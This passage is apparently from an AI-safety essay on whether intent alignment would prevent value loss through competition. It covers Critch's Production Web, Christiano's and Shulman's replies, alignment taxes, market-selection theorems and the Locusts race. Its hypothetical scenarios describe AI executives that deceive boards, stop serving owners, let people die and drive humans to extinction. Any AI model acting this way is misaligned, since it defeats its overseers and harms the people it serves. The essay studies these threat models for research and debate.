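The hospital could be in either position. If its managers asked for one system to run everything, they got what they wanted, though they are now stuck with it. If the system talked them into it so that they could never switch it off, it was not faithful, because a faithful system would have warned them.

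Hendrycks also imagines a war in which generals are sure they will lose unless they give their AI weapons more autonomy, as the enemy is doing. They accept an estimated 10% chance of losing control of the weapons. Faithful weapons would remove that risk, but both sides would still be under pressure to hand over decisions, and the war would continue.

A feral AI system is harder to classify because it may have no principal. If it escaped from a laboratory by accident, nobody wanted it to spread, and a faithful system would have stayed where it was. If a criminal released it so that it would spread, it is doing what he wanted, at least until its descendants change so much that they no longer serve him.

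## Would solving intent alignment prevent value loss through competition?

Hendrycks's generals would feel pressure to hand decisions to machines even if the machines always obeyed. In March 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which contains several stories in which pressure of this kind ends in human extinction. He blamed no single person, company or machine. Christiano, Shulman and the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied in the comments that these were stories about ordinary misalignment, and that the disasters would not happen if the AI systems really served their owners.

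### The Production Web

Critch's main story begins with software that helps managers. It analyzes a company's cash flow, messages and working methods and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that it can run their staff directly. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind, so automation spreads through nearly every industry and replaces even some chief executives. Mostly automated companies in construction, materials, property and utilities start trading with one another, since they can close deals faster than companies that wait for people to make decisions. Once they have factories whose robots can build almost anything, they form a self-sufficient "production web". Within a few years most of them have no human workers, and the people who left have received generous retirement packages.

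For a while everyone gets cheap goods. The companies find banks too slow and pay each other in digital currencies, so regulators can no longer trace the payments. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or only keeping them quiet. Competition cases against the companies fail because they depend on showing harm to consumers, and consumers are getting low prices. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people cannot live without them. The companies then no longer have a reason to please anybody. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines don't need, gradually run out.

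Critch retold the story with different details. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, some banks keep up by automating, and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules then attract the companies and boom, until the stricter countries relax their rules or become irrelevant. In the fastest version, software organizations broker deals in a digital currency. Five exist on day 30, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. They give away houses and run news sites that print flattering stories, so few people want to stop them.

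### A process that does not depend on who takes part

These versions share what Critch called a robust agent-agnostic process. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one of them gets distracted and wanders off, the others keep going and she hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because the people in front choose the way, but different people may be in front at different times. Anyone who wants to keep one walker away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

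In the Production Web, competition pushes companies to automate. A company that keeps its human managers loses business until it automates or closes, and it makes little difference which company automates first. Critch concluded that fixing one AI system, or shutting down one company, would not change the outcome. He proposed giving every agent strong preferences against human extinction and reducing the pressure to produce to a tolerable level, and thought both were arguably necessary. He also thought that some processes of this kind were good, and endorsed a proposal to use market-like competition to find better ways of regulating AI.

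The stories explain the concept but are weak evidence that such a process exists, because Critch wrote every version to end the same way. One commenter objected that the companies in the stories nearly always make the most efficient change available, whereas real companies can stay inefficient for years and customers sometimes revolt.

### What would a loyal chief executive do?

Kosoy thought the management software clearly did not share its users' goals. Critch asked whether she inferred this from the bad ending or from a particular decision, and offered to explain how a well-aligned system might have made that decision.

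Christiano asked about several decisions that a loyal AI chief executive would face in the production web. For example, at a cement company whose shareholders want dividends, safe streets and somewhere pleasant to live, it could automate the kilns, trade with other automated companies and reinvest as heavily as any rival. Competition would force it to make cement efficiently, but Christiano could not see why the AI would stop delivering the proceeds to the shareholders. If water were running short, he would expect it to work as hard to secure water for them as it did to secure electricity for the kilns. It would also explain to the board where things were heading, since everyone involved would want to avoid that outcome.

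Critch had written that the companies' true objectives were large, opaque networks of parameters, tuned early on to produce profitable habits. Christiano took this as a direct statement that the companies were misaligned. Critch said he would have called them "imperfectly aligned" but was happy to use "misaligned".

Another commenter doubted that companies have the goal Christiano was assuming. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where its shareholders live, or by ruining a competitor whose shares they also own. An AI system that faithfully pursued the share price would do the same. So a lot depends on whether the system is aligned with the company's official goal or with the people who own the company. Owners could vote to change the goal, but someone with a few shares in each of forty companies seldom votes on anything. Christiano's loyal executive is loyal to the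 owners, and companies would have to want that kind of loyalty and pay for it.

### How aligned is aligned enough?

Critch replied that Christiano was using "aligned" as a yes-or-no term, while he himself used it as a matter of degree. He thought it was dangerous to treat a number very close to 1 as if it were 1. For example, 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, whereas 1 stays at 1.

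That arithmetic applies only if errors compound. Suppose an AI system pays a company's invoices and gets one in 10,000 wrong. After a million payments it has made about 100 mistakes, and if the accountants recover the money, the company is almost as well off as it would be with a perfect system. Now suppose the AI chief executive designs its own successor, and each generation keeps 99.99% of the previous one's concern for the owners. After 10,000 generations about 37% of that concern remains, and after a million almost none does.

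Even errors that carry over do little harm if somebody repairs them often enough. Suppose the system's alignment shrinks by 0.01% with each decision, and every 1,000 decisions the board reviews it and closes half the gap to perfect alignment. Its alignment settles into a cycle between about 83% and 91%. If the board reviews it only every 10,000 decisions, the cycle runs between about 23% and 61%. Without reviews, alignment falls toward zero.

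Critch's scenario gives a reason to expect boards to review less. The automated executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The board then decides that the meetings are slowing the company down and tells the executive to act without them. The executive may warn that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement, and antitrust law may make one harder to reach. If this is right, competition leads boards to stop correcting errors, which then compound.

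He also considered whether a sufficiently well-aligned system would correct itself and move towards perfect alignment without supervision. He doubted that many systems would be close enough to do this, or that anyone could say how close they would need to be without knowing how the people involved were bargaining with one another.

Christiano thought Critch's executive was misaligned in the most ordinary way. If you have to check on someone every day to stop him from taking your belongings and refusing to return them, he is not on your side. A board that cancels its weekly meeting accepts a somewhat worse match between its wishes and the company's decisions, but the executive must know that it hasn't agreed to die of thirst. Haste could explain why the company closes a factory the board would have kept open, but it cannot explain the end of the story unless the executive had stopped caring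 about the board for some other reason.

A third commenter guessed that the two men disagreed about how hard the reviews would be. If a small team could do one in a couple of days, Critch's system would start out only slightly misaligned, and the main danger would be a market that punished companies for taking that time. Lower competitive pressure and better institutions would then help a great deal. But a review might take a large share of the effort that went into training the system, and it might take more as AI improved. Boards could then lose track of their systems even without rivals. Christiano's story of the world with excellent sensors, published a week after Critch's post, describes people who keep checking for years and still fail.

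### Small faults in many agents

In another commenter's example, two AI systems each give nine-tenths of their weight to human values and one-tenth to controlling resources. Both are mostly aligned, but they compete so ruthlessly that they make the Earth uninhabitable.

An example with more systems shows how such a small fault could matter. Suppose there are twenty systems, and the Earth is worth 100 points to people. Each system can seize a region, which destroys 5 of those points and gives the system resources that it values at 50. Each gives a weight of 0.9 to what people value and 0.1 to its own resources, so by seizing a region it loses 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and gains 0.1 × 50 = 5. All twenty therefore seize a region, and nothing of value to people remains. Each system ends with a score of 5, but would have scored 90 if they had all held back.

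Either an enforceable agreement or slightly better alignment would save them. With weights of 0.91 and 0.09, a system that seized a region would lose 4.55 and gain 4.5, so none would do it. In this example, Critch is right that a small shortfall in alignment can be disastrous, and Christiano is right that work on alignment can prevent such a disaster.

The second solution is unavailable if the weights are the principals' own. Imagine twenty governments that care mostly about the planet and a little about their own territory, each with a perfectly loyal AI system. The arithmetic is the same, and each AI seizes a region for its government. The only remaining solution is an agreement among the governments, although a loyal AI would tell its government that they all need one.

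The same commenter doubted that advanced systems would behave so stupidly. An AI system that chose actions it expected people to approve of would see that nobody approves of a ruined planet. And a system that was bad at bargaining would probably also be bad at acquiring resources.

### Two cultures that drift

Critch gave another scenario, in which AI systems do what their operators intend throughout. Two cultures, A and B, have powerful AI and want to preserve human values. Within A, a group forms that cares more about efficient business than about anything else. The change is too slight to prompt the leaders of A and B to meet and agree on a limit. The group grows influential and makes A more productive through fully automated companies. By the time B feels threatened, A's leaders are too weak to restrain the group, so B lets a similar group grow within its own culture. Eventually people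 who don't much care whether humanity survives are in charge, and later they lose control too, perhaps willingly.

As Critch pointed out, the technology in this story is aligned with the people who use it. The harm would remain under the diagnostic test, so this would be value loss through competition even by Christiano's definitions.

Christiano asked why the efficiency-minded group would win. People who care about human flourishing can invest too, and he thought that even people who saved nearly everything would gain on them very slowly. Keeping everybody safe and increasingly comfortable would take only a small fraction of B's wealth. If the group won because it was willing to use AI systems that B thought untrustworthy, its advantage would still come from misalignment.

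Critch answered that members of B will often find it easiest to gain influence by copying the efficiency-minded group's methods or investing in its companies. Those companies would then be everywhere, and they could cooperate easily because they all want the same simple thing. He drew on Wei Dai's suggestion that groups with uniform values might outcompete mixed ones. For example, a laboratory and a manufacturer with the same goal can share their research freely, while others would haggle over it.

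Christiano replied that copying makes sense only if the group is already better at gaining influence, which was what Critch needed to explain. He also doubted that companies selected for profit would be generous to one another. If an American manufacturer gave its discoveries to Chinese competitors, it would do worse than one that sold them, and the market would select against it. Critch said that two monopolies might still agree to charge each other less if both benefited. But two monopolies whose owners care about their children could do the same, and Critch did not explain why companies without such owners would be better at it, so the two-cultures story describes a possible drift without yet explaining what would cause it.

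### Governments with truthful advisers

Shulman looked at the role of governments. He put the combined economy of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion and China's at more than $14 trillion, with AI and computing even more concentrated. These powers already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than extinction. Despite their rivalry, they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons.

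Suppose intent alignment worked well enough that a government's AI would not lie to it about a coming catastrophe. Very capable AI advisers would then tell the leaders in Washington and Beijing that unregulated competition was going to kill everyone, including them. The AIs could also help each government stop any company that tried to overthrow it. The major powers would be few enough to make a bargain feasible, and rich enough to sacrifice a lot and still stay ahead of smaller competitors. Shulman compared their motive to the fear of nuclear war, which motivates leaders much more than a wish to do the right amount about climate change.

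Critch asked him how confident he was that American and Chinese culture would not race to the bottom in giving up control. Critch's own estimate was a 10% or higher chance this century of such a race, in which two or more cultures would gradually give up control over their technology and its safety until humanity died out against its will. He gave at most about a 3% chance to a single power or system taking over the world. Both estimates had fallen a good deal over the previous three years, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were pressing harder for regulation.

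Shulman thought that reasonably good alignment, which he described as AI that tries to help you and doesn't lie to you or murder you, would remove a large majority of the risk. He agreed that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, but thought they probably wouldn't. He did not think Critch's 10% counted against his view, since an AI rebellion could easily involve software from several companies or countries, perhaps because one of them had skimped on alignment to get ahead. That would be a race to the bottom by Critch's definition and a failure of alignment by Shulman's. The two estimates therefore overlap, and comparing 10% with 3% does not show whether better alignment or better agreements would save more lives.

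Shulman's argument is strongest where the harm is sudden, enormous and personal to the people in charge. An adviser who can show a president that she will be dead in ten years will get her attention, but an equally truthful warning that music and holidays will be rarer in two centuries may have no effect. A good forecaster can add up small steps that would otherwise escape notice, as they do in Critch's two cultures, but the leaders still have to care about the total.

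He also named a condition that could fail, because AI might let tiny companies or countries match the great powers, or build weapons of mass destruction, before the great powers could block them. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) considers such a future, in which AI systems that follow their owners' intentions keep spreading. Whoever was ahead would have to do something drastic to stop the spread. The people in charge might not dare, might try and fail, or might start a nuclear war. Governments would be more likely than companies to act, but also more likely to start a war. The essay predicts that if nobody stopped the spread, such systems could multiply until there was a disaster, even though each one obeyed its owner.

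### Faithful and incompetent

Critch's post also contains a short story called Flash War. Two countries build AI systems to monitor each other's weapons, and each promises to annihilate the other if it detects an attack. Then a system malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening. In one version the machines retaliate automatically, and in another human officers retaliate by following their public instructions. Critch thought better detectors would help, but he also blamed the habit of answering large threats with large threats.

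A commenter turned this into a test case for Shulman, in which leaders hand military decisions to AI systems they wrongly believe are competent. The systems try to serve the leaders, advise them in good faith to make hair-trigger threats, and explain those threats honestly. The threats trigger a war that moves too fast for people to intervene, and both sides lose everything, even though nobody lied and no leader knowingly took a huge risk.

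Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much to systems that were so bad at the job. AI capable enough for governments to trust it with nuclear weapons should also be able to forecast what might go wrong. Suppose two countries each have a system with a 0.5% chance a year of a false alarm that starts a war. Over thirty years the chance of war is about 26%, and a well-calibrated adviser would say so before anybody made the threat. The leaders might go ahead anyway, but they would know the risk.

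The commenter thought leaders might see AI beating people at many other tasks and assume it was good at this one too. Fear of falling behind would encourage them to skip the tests. Armies have trusted overconfident bureaucracies before, and once a war had started, leaders might think the machines were better placed to fight it than they were.

The systems in this exchange count as aligned because their mistakes are honest. Without those mistakes, war would depend on what risks the leaders choose to take. Flash War therefore shows that intent alignment is not enough to make AI safe, but it is a poor example of value loss through selection, because nobody in it gains resources by caring less about anything.

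### Two kinds of alignment tax

An alignment tax is the extra resources or lost performance involved in making an AI system pursue the intended goal. In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith distinguished two sources of this tax. One is technical, since it may be harder to direct an AI system at something good than at something easy to measure, such as clicks. The other is the content of good values, and it would remain even if engineers could direct AI at any goal without difficulty.

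Suppose two shipping companies use AI to win contracts. The first wants to deal honestly. It spends 5% of its profits training its AI to be reliably honest and loses another 8% because it won't bribe port officials. The second company saves both amounts. Better alignment research could remove the 5% cost, but the first company would still be 8% behind, because its AI would refuse to pay bribes, as its owners want. Only a law that made bribery expensive for both companies would close that gap.

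Carlsmith listed several more ways in which people's values could put them at a competitive disadvantage. Someone who objects to suffering will refuse a strategy that works by exploiting others. Someone who wants future generations to keep their values must spend resources to prevent drift, while a competitor who cares less about drift can use those resources elsewhere. People who stop to consider whether they are making a mistake may lose to people who don't. Some values may also be harder to persuade others to adopt. He thought this second tax was the clearest way to express the worry of people who feel that something would still be frightening after alignment was solved.

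Good values could also be a competitive advantage rather than a tax. A company known for refusing bribes may get cheaper insurance, and people who stop to think avoid some expensive errors. Carlsmith lists reasons to expect a disadvantage but does not estimate its size.

Christiano thought that, apart from the technical burden of alignment, achieving human values would take extremely few resources. If so, competition to avoid using those resources would be too weak to matter. Critch agreed that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run, but he expected careless power-seekers to pull ahead quickly in the early years of powerful AI. He also thought the need to coordinate was itself a large burden. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how large the burdens other than alignment would be during the first few decades of powerful AI.

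### What intent alignment would remove, reduce and leave

Rohin Shah, who summarized the debate for his newsletter, thought that the Production Web required failures of both AI alignment and coordination, and that fixing either would make it much less plausible. That describes the story well as Critch wrote it, but the harms in it, and in the cases the commenters added, depend on alignment to different degrees.

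| Harm | Effect of solving intent alignment |
|---|---|
| AI executives stop paying their owners, hide dangers from them or let them die | Removes it |
| Companies or states race towards a disaster that their own leaders would hate | Reduces it, if few powers need to agree and they have time |
| Loyal AI systems start a war through a mistake | Reduces it only if the systems are also competent and leaders heed their forecasts |
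| Owners give up things they like, because rivals have | Reduces it if they can reach a bargain; otherwise leaves it |
| People who care less about others gain wealth and power faster | Leaves it |
| Loyal AI systems harm people who have no AI or property of their own | Leaves it |

Intent alignment would remove the first harm by definition, which would prevent the Production Web's ending, at least for the people who own the companies. It would also remove the deception in the story, so the board would know what its company was doing.

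How much alignment would reduce these harms depends on how well AI systems bargain, and the participants disagreed about this less than their argument suggested. Kosoy argued that aligned systems could design ways for AI systems to cooperate, and that even uncooperative systems would have a reason to become cooperative if others might be doing the same. Another commenter asked why loyal chief executives who all foresaw the same disaster wouldn't start brokering an agreement among their companies. Christiano accepted that aligned systems do not automatically bargain well, but he thought most of Critch's proposed research on cooperation could wait until AI systems could help with it.

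Solving alignment would make later agreements easier, but people may need an agreement first to have enough time to solve it. Shulman thought the most important coordination problems come before alignment is solved, between the people developing AI. When a company skips safety tests to release first, or a government lets it, nobody yet has a trustworthy AI system to advise them. Critch thought companies would release a system once it was reliable enough to give them an advantage over competitors, even though it might be far less reliable than it needs to be to keep humanity safe. Christiano also doubted that commercial incentives would lead companies to make their systems safe enough, because customers would be happy with a misaligned system that appeared to be doing a good job.

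Harm to people whom no AI system serves is the easiest to overlook of the harms that intent alignment leaves. A cement company's AI might serve its shareholders perfectly and still drain the river that a village of non-shareholders drinks from. A government with power and an AI adviser can stop or tax the company on the villagers' behalf. Without such a government, no AI system in this example works for the villagers, and making every system more loyal would not give them one that does.

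## Does long-run competition select what agents want, or only patience and saving?

Loyal AI systems would not stop people who care less about others from growing richer than everyone else, if caring less makes people richer. But a simple argument suggests that caring less makes no difference to wealth in the long run. A patient investor who wants to fill the galaxy with happy families and an equally patient one who wants to fill it with paperclips will both start by earning money, buying machines and protecting what they own. They will act the same way until one begins on the families and the other on the paperclips. Competition can reward only what they do before then, so it favors neither.

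Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gave this argument its usual name. The assumption is that people could do something equivalent to whatever an AI system with bad goals and similar resources could do to gain influence over the far future. People would then end up with about as much influence as the AI system, and could decide later how to use it.

Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses. If the second player had a method that always won, the first player could put a cross anywhere, then pretend to be the second player and follow the same method. An extra cross never hurts, so both players would be certain to win, which is impossible. The proof rules out such a method, but it doesn't identify where the first player should play. Christiano's assumption is more demanding, because people would have to carry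 out the strategy they were copying.

In the comments on the post, Wei Dai doubted that they could. Christiano had earlier described AI assistants with narrow aims, such as booking an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Such an assistant is easy to supervise, but it will not outmanoeuvre a rival that plans decades ahead. Wei Dai thought that an assistant that respected its owner's mistakes would do much worse than one that didn't, especially if other AI systems were ready to exploit them.

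Christiano replied that he had a broader instruction in mind. An owner could tell her AI system to make money and keep her in control of the company and its profits. The AI would choose the methods, using everything a rival would know about which resources are worth having. She would have to trust it with a great deal, so the strategy-stealing assumption is not much use to people whose AI systems are misaligned.

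### What a market selects for

Economists have studied the related question of whether markets move money from traders with false beliefs to traders with true ones. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proved that when markets are complete, whether a consumer survives in the long run depends only on how much she discounts the future and how accurate her beliefs are. Markets are complete if people can trade claims on every possible event at every date. A consumer fails to survive if her consumption shrinks towards zero.

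A conference paper by the same economists, Blume and Easley's *The Market Organism* (2006), works out a simple case. In each period chance picks one of several events, always with the same probabilities. Trader i has a discount factor β_i between 0 and 1, which is the weight she gives to the next period compared with this one. The true probability of event k is ρ_k, and she believes it is ρ_ik. Her survival index is

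log β_i − Σ_k ρ_k log(ρ_k / ρ_ik)

The sum measures how far her beliefs are from the truth and is zero if she is exactly right. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes, but having the highest index does not guarantee survival.

Suppose Anna and Ben bet every year on a fair coin. Anna has a discount factor of 0.97 and knows the coin is fair, so her index is log 0.97, or about −0.030. Ben is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.98, but he thinks heads comes up 60% of the time. His discount factor contributes −0.020 to his index and his mistake lowers it by another 0.020, for a total of about −0.041. He loses money on his bets faster than he gains it by saving more, so he vanishes. If he believed that heads came up 55% of the time, his index would be −0.025. Anna would then vanish, even though she is right about the coin, and the market would end up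 pricing bets as if Ben were right.

This kind of selection can be slow. If Anna and Ben each value every doubling of consumption equally, the simplest assumption economists use, Anna's spending relative to Ben's halves about every 130 years.

The index does not include what either trader enjoys. A trader who gives up a meal today for two meals next year gets the two meals whether he plans to eat them, give them away or burn them as a sacrifice. But the proof assumes that the value each trader places on an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as his consumption nears zero, that no trader treats a possible event as impossible, and that the total amount of goods stays within fixed limits. Blume and Easley note that their conclusions still hold if the upper limit on goods rises slowly enough but may fail if it rises too quickly.

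The model also has only one good, no theft and no children, so it can't represent most of the ways that caring about something might weaken a competitor. It supports the narrower claim that among honest traders with secure property, what people want money for doesn't determine who ends up with it.

### When the economy grows

Even that claim needs changing if the economy grows. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studied investors who disagree about how fast the economy will grow on average. He found that survival depends on the accuracy of their beliefs, their patience and their relative risk aversion. The last of these measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as a person gets richer. (Yan writes his index so that the lowest score wins.)

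Someone who expects to be rich in fifty years, and to get little out of extra money by then, has a reason to spend more now. Suppose the economy grows 2% a year and nearly all the wealth belongs to people with a relative risk aversion of 1. Someone who is just as patient and well informed, but has a relative risk aversion of 3, will increase their spending only a third as fast. Their share of the economy's consumption will halve about every fifty years.

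This means that some values do affect who survives. A woman who wants a comfortable house, good friends and August off needs little more once she has them. The investor who wants as many happy families as possible may want the billionth as much as the first, and the paperclip investor feels the same about paperclips. In a growing economy, selection would favour both investors over the woman, but neither over the other. Selection could therefore remove modest ambitions even if it treated all larger ones alike, though this inference goes beyond Yan's model, which is about investors and asset prices.

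Blume and Easley add that when markets are incomplete, tastes can matter for survival and the result fails. No real market is complete. A family cannot, for example, buy insurance against a revolution in 2400 or sell a claim on its great-grandchildren's earnings. A theorem about complete markets can therefore show that values need not matter for survival, without ruling out that they will in practice.

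### Why people are not more patient

If competition favours patience, it is odd that people have so little of it. In 1994 the anthropologist Alan Rogers proposed that natural selection had made us moderately impatient. A child carries half of each parent's genes, so a benefit to the child does only half as much to spread a parent's genes as the same benefit to the parent would. Selection should therefore favour people who discount the future by about half for each generation. If a generation lasts thirty years, that is a little over 2% a year. Economists have since criticized details of his model.

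An upload that copies itself passes on everything, so the reason for the halving no longer applies. Hanson has predicted that competition will eventually favour agents who take a very long view, even though few people do now.

During the transition, impatience could considerably reduce people's influence over the far future. Suppose people own 90% of the world's wealth but invest only a fifth of it in the far future, while AI systems own the other 10% and invest all of it there. People are then investing 18% of the world's wealth in the far future and the AI systems 10%, so the AI systems have about 36% of the influence over it. Christiano suggested that this kind of loss happens once and does not grow. Afterward, the two groups of long-term investors follow the same strategy, so their shares stay the same.

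Wei Dai thought this answer too glib. If people would decide on reflection that they should have cared more about the far future, a single loss of that size could still destroy much of what they would have wanted. Christiano shared the worry that people might not understand or care about the far future. He also worried that they would hand their resources to a misaligned AI system because it seemed like a good idea at the time. That would be worse than spending the money, since it would add to a competitor's share.

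### How fast do spenders fall behind?

In his exchange with Critch about automated companies, Christiano said that if the average person saves 99% and he saves only 95%, his share of the world will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

A formula helps to check this. Let S be the fraction of income that people save on average and s the fraction that one person saves. If all wealth earns the same return, her wealth grows at a rate proportional to s, and total wealth grows at a rate proportional to S. By the time total wealth has multiplied by G, hers has multiplied by G^(s/S). Her share of the total has therefore multiplied by

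G^(s/S − 1)

With s = 0.95, S = 0.99 and G = 10,000, her share falls to about 0.69 of its original size. Christiano did not show his working, but he may have been thinking of people saving a fraction of their wealth instead of their income. Suppose the average person keeps 99% of their wealth each time the economy doubles, and Christiano keeps 95%. He then loses about 4% of his share with every doubling. Growth of 10,000-fold takes about thirteen doublings, which leaves him with 0.58 of his original share, fairly described as "about half".

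Either way, the decline is slow. At 3% growth a year, the economy needs about 310 years to grow 10,000-fold, and the spender would end up thousands of times richer than at the start. But the same difference does far more damage if growth continues. At G = 10³⁰, very roughly the step from the energy people use now to the output of a couple of million galaxies, the formula gives about 0.06 and the other method about 0.02. That much growth would take about 2,300 years at 3% a year, if it were possible.

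Nobody needs to spend 5% of a couple of million galaxies on keeping people comfortable, though. Christiano thought that the amount of consumption needed for human safety and the present quality of life was quite low. If that amount stays fixed while wealth grows, the loss stops growing as well. Suppose a family starts with wealth W, earns a return r on it, and always spends a fixed amount c per year. After t years its wealth is

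(W − c/r) e^(rt) + c/r

If c is 5% of the family's initial income, c/r is 5% of W. The family ends up with 95% as much as a rival who saves everything, and that share is almost the same after a century of growth as after a million years.

The table compares several costs, each as a fraction of what the spender would have had by behaving like its rivals. The row on honest trading uses the example of the shipping company that loses 8% of its profits by refusing bribes, assuming it reinvests the same share of its profits as its rivals do.

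| Cost of caring about something | After growth of 10,000-fold | After growth of 10³⁰-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Saves 95% of income while others save 99% | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| Keeps 95% of wealth per doubling while others keep 99% | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Trades honestly and earns 8% less | 0.48 | 0.004 |
| Spends a fixed amount, 5% of its starting income | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The frail humans on Carlsmith's list of possible disadvantages could belong in the last row, since they don't need more air as their civilization gets richer. But the initial size of a fixed cost matters. If protecting people took 60% of a society's income in the early years, it would finish with 40% of what a careless rival had. If it took more than the whole income, the society would run out of money before growth could help. A fixed cost also takes the largest fraction of income in the first years of powerful AI, which is when Critch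 expected careless power-seekers to pull ahead.

Christiano added that governments already move far more wealth from high savers to low savers through taxes than his example involves. He could imagine low-tax countries gaining business from the others, but he thought this would happen even more slowly, and that war usually takes people's property much faster.

### Values that cannot wait

Copying a rival's strategy is easiest for someone who can put off everything she cares about. An investor who wants happy families in distant galaxies can let her money grow for a billion years before spending it. Anyone who cares about people alive today has to spend money today, as a mother does to feed her child. This spending is a fixed cost that puts her at a limited disadvantage, unless competitors use their early lead to take everything.

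Moral constraints are harder to confine, because someone who refuses to cheat, exploit people or run terrible risks has to refuse every time the opportunity comes up, and the opportunities grow with the economy. This is why honest trading does so badly in the table. The 8% is only an illustration, and nobody has measured what honesty would cost in an economy run by AI. If honesty turns out to raise profits, the same arithmetic will favour honest companies just as strongly.

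Carlsmith also doubts that agents can be placed on a single scale from least to most competitive. Whether a shark or a gorilla wins depends on whether they fight in water or on land. Similarly, a company that cheats may beat an honest one where customers buy only once, but it loses where they come back for forty years. Both companies could then survive, an outcome that neither row of the table describes.

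A law against bribery would spare the honest company this cost, and a tax on everyone could likewise pay to protect people who cannot protect themselves. Without such a law, the strategy-stealing assumption does not help the honest company, because the company would have to copy its rivals' bribery.

### Wanting the same thing a thousand years later

Someone who saves for a thousand years also has to want the same thing at the end. She might replace her AI systems hundreds of times, and each new one could understand her wishes slightly differently. Checking them all takes time, and a competitor who is happy for any successor to inherit, whatever it wants, can skip the checks.

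A blogger who sees at least a 30% chance that competition will go on shaping values forever bases the argument mainly on this difference. Many colonies and mercenary armies eventually turned against the countries that sent them out. Yet some of those colonies became enormously influential, and so did the countries that had taken the risk of founding them, through their colonies. Some people give money away while they are young because they are afraid they won't want to later, and others avoid learning things that might disturb their faith. They protect their values, but they may end up with less money and knowledge than people who risk having their values change.

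The blogger expects selection to favour some concern for stable values, though not as much as possible. To see why, suppose three designers of AI systems each make copies every year.

| Designer | Copies per year from each system | Fraction that keep its values | Copies that keep its values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 3 | 80% | 2.4 |
| Careful | 2.2 | 100% | 2.2 |
| Obsessive | 1.5 | 100% | 1.5 |

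The reckless designer's values spread fastest, even though a fifth of its copies abandon them every year. The copies that abandon them also make copies, and some of their new values may spread faster still. If 30% abandoned the designer's values instead of 20%, the reckless designer would have only 2.1 faithful copies, and the careful designer's values would spread faster. The best amount of checking depends on how many resources it takes and how often copies abandon their designer's values, and nobody knows either number for advanced AI.

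Machines, unlike cells, can copy data almost perfectly, as Shulman pointed out in his 2012 post. That would protect a design that never changes. Competition is more dangerous when designs have to improve, because engineers, human or AI, then deliberately change most of the system. They could keep the goal unchanged in its own file, but present AI systems have no such file. Even if future ones did, a goal written in terms of an old system's concepts might change meaning once a new system replaced those concepts.

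Drift should therefore do most damage while technology is changing quickly. A civilization that had discovered nearly everything useful could settle on a design and copy it exactly, keeping its values the same for as long as it liked. The paperclip investor would also have to spend resources to prevent drift, since its successors might lose interest in paperclips. If competition favors agents that don't care what comes after them, it works against every fixed goal, good or absurd.

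### How much would locusts gain?

Most of this would not apply to Carlsmith's locusts, because they have no families to start later and nothing to protect in the meantime. Shulman concluded in his 2012 post on the race between Locusts and Eudaimonians that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts.

Shulman argues that a self-copying probe, like the seeds in Hanson's model, would have to carry an AI system, star maps and a vast store of technical knowledge, which might take up many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions to build happy societies at the end might add a billionth to that. The probe could even carry just a single order to obey messages sent after it. Since the data is only a small part of the probe, Shulman guessed that the extra instructions might slow it by a trillionth. The Eudaimonians would then travel 9,999,999,999.99 light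 years in the time the Locusts travelled 10 billion.

Whether a handicap of that size matters depends on how far they race. Suppose both sides start 10 light years apart and travel in straight lines at constant speeds through space that isn't expanding. If the Locusts are faster by a small fraction ε, the Eudaimonians are first to reach the stars inside a ball with a radius of about 5/ε light years, and the Locusts get everything else.

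For a handicap of one in a trillion, the radius is 5 trillion light years. Nobody can travel that far in our universe, because the expansion of space carries distant galaxies away too fast to catch. Shulman put the limit at a few billion light years. Within that distance, the two sides would split the stars almost evenly. But if the handicap is 1%, the ball has a radius of about 500 light years, and the Eudaimonians end up with a tiny patch of one galaxy.

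Distance also helps the Eudaimonians. If the two sides started a billion light years apart and could each settle the galaxies within about 10 billion light years, a 1% handicap would leave the Eudaimonians with roughly 46% instead of half. Civilizations that started on the same planet would not have this protection.

So it matters a lot whether the handicap is closer to a trillionth or to 1%. Carlsmith worries that the Locusts could burn whole galaxies for speed, which might give them a larger advantage than saving the weight of a few instructions. Shulman replies that the Eudaimonians would burn some galaxies too. Suppose burning one galaxy wins an extra 1% of the unclaimed galaxies. While a billion are unclaimed, burning one wins ten million others, so the Eudaimonians should burn it. When only fifty are left, burning one wins half a galaxy, so they stop and the Locusts carry on. The two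 strategies differ only near the end, when there is little left to win.

Shulman did not estimate how many galaxies the race would destroy before then, and that number could be large. His argument shows that Locusts would have little advantage over patient opponents, but it doesn't show that the winners would have much left. If the Eudaimonians had no rivals, they could save most of what both sides would burn in the race.

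In a comment on the post, Hanson agreed that settlers could control much of what remains if they first compete as hard as everyone else and start using their stars only once they are too far behind to affect the race. He added that this requires a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that giving a probe self-control is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Another commenter asked who would pay to send out happy societies and get nothing back. Shulman thought the Locusts would have more trouble raising money, because the first launch would take a huge effort and a machine that only makes more machines isn't an exciting cause. He thought it would be easier to raise money for probes that might one day send resources home or defend the people who built them.

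### Holding on to what you have

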